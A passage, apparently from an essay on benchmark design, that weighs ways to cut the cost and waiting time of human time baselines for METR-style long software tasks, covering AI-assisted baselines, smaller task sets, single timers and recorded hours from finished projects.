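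People could also use AI during the task. This might make recruitment easier, since few programmers now want to work for months without it, and it would shorten the wait. But the unit would change with every new model. A task that takes 1,000 hours with last year's tools might take 300 with this year's. A builder could instead record the combined cost of a person's time and the AI they used. But that cost would fall as AI got cheaper, so builders would have to reprice the tasks every year or so.

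### Fewer tasks, or fewer people on each

Cutting the set from 50 tasks to ten reduces the cost of the baselines by 80% but doesn't shorten the wait, because somebody still has to finish the longest task. The smaller set also more than doubles the random error. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of the statistical method, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 illustrates the problem with depending on a few long tasks.

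Timing one person per task instead of two halves the cost but reduces accuracy by less than half. By METR's figures for the spread between people, 80% of single times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of two-person averages are within about a factor of two. For a fixed number of paid hours, it's probably better to time one person on each of 50 tasks than two people on each of 25, because the larger set covers more kinds of work, even though each task is measured less accurately. But builders would have to write twice as many tasks, and any task that its one person failed would have no measured time.

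### Projects that somebody has already finished

People have already completed many 1,000-hour projects. If a company kept good records of the hours worked, a benchmark builder can get a measured time without waiting 25 weeks. Buying finished work can also be much cheaper than commissioning it, as it was for the Remote Labor Index.

Recorded hours differ from METR's timed attempts. They may include meetings, interruptions and changes of plan, or leave out unrecorded evening work. The people who did the work often knew the project well, while METR times newcomers. Companies are also more likely to keep and share records of projects that succeeded. Someone still has to turn each project into a task with clear instructions and a reliable check, which may mean removing the vague goals and outside dependencies that made it take 1,000 hours.

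Most open-source software also has no record of working time, only a public history of changes. Estimates of that time can be very uncertain even when anyone can read the code, as with Epoch AI's very wide estimate for the bioinformatics toolkit in MirrorCode. Programmers now use AI for so much of their work that hours recorded in 2026 are a poor measure of what a person could do alone. Older records don't have this problem, but if the project is public, models have probably seen the finished code in training.
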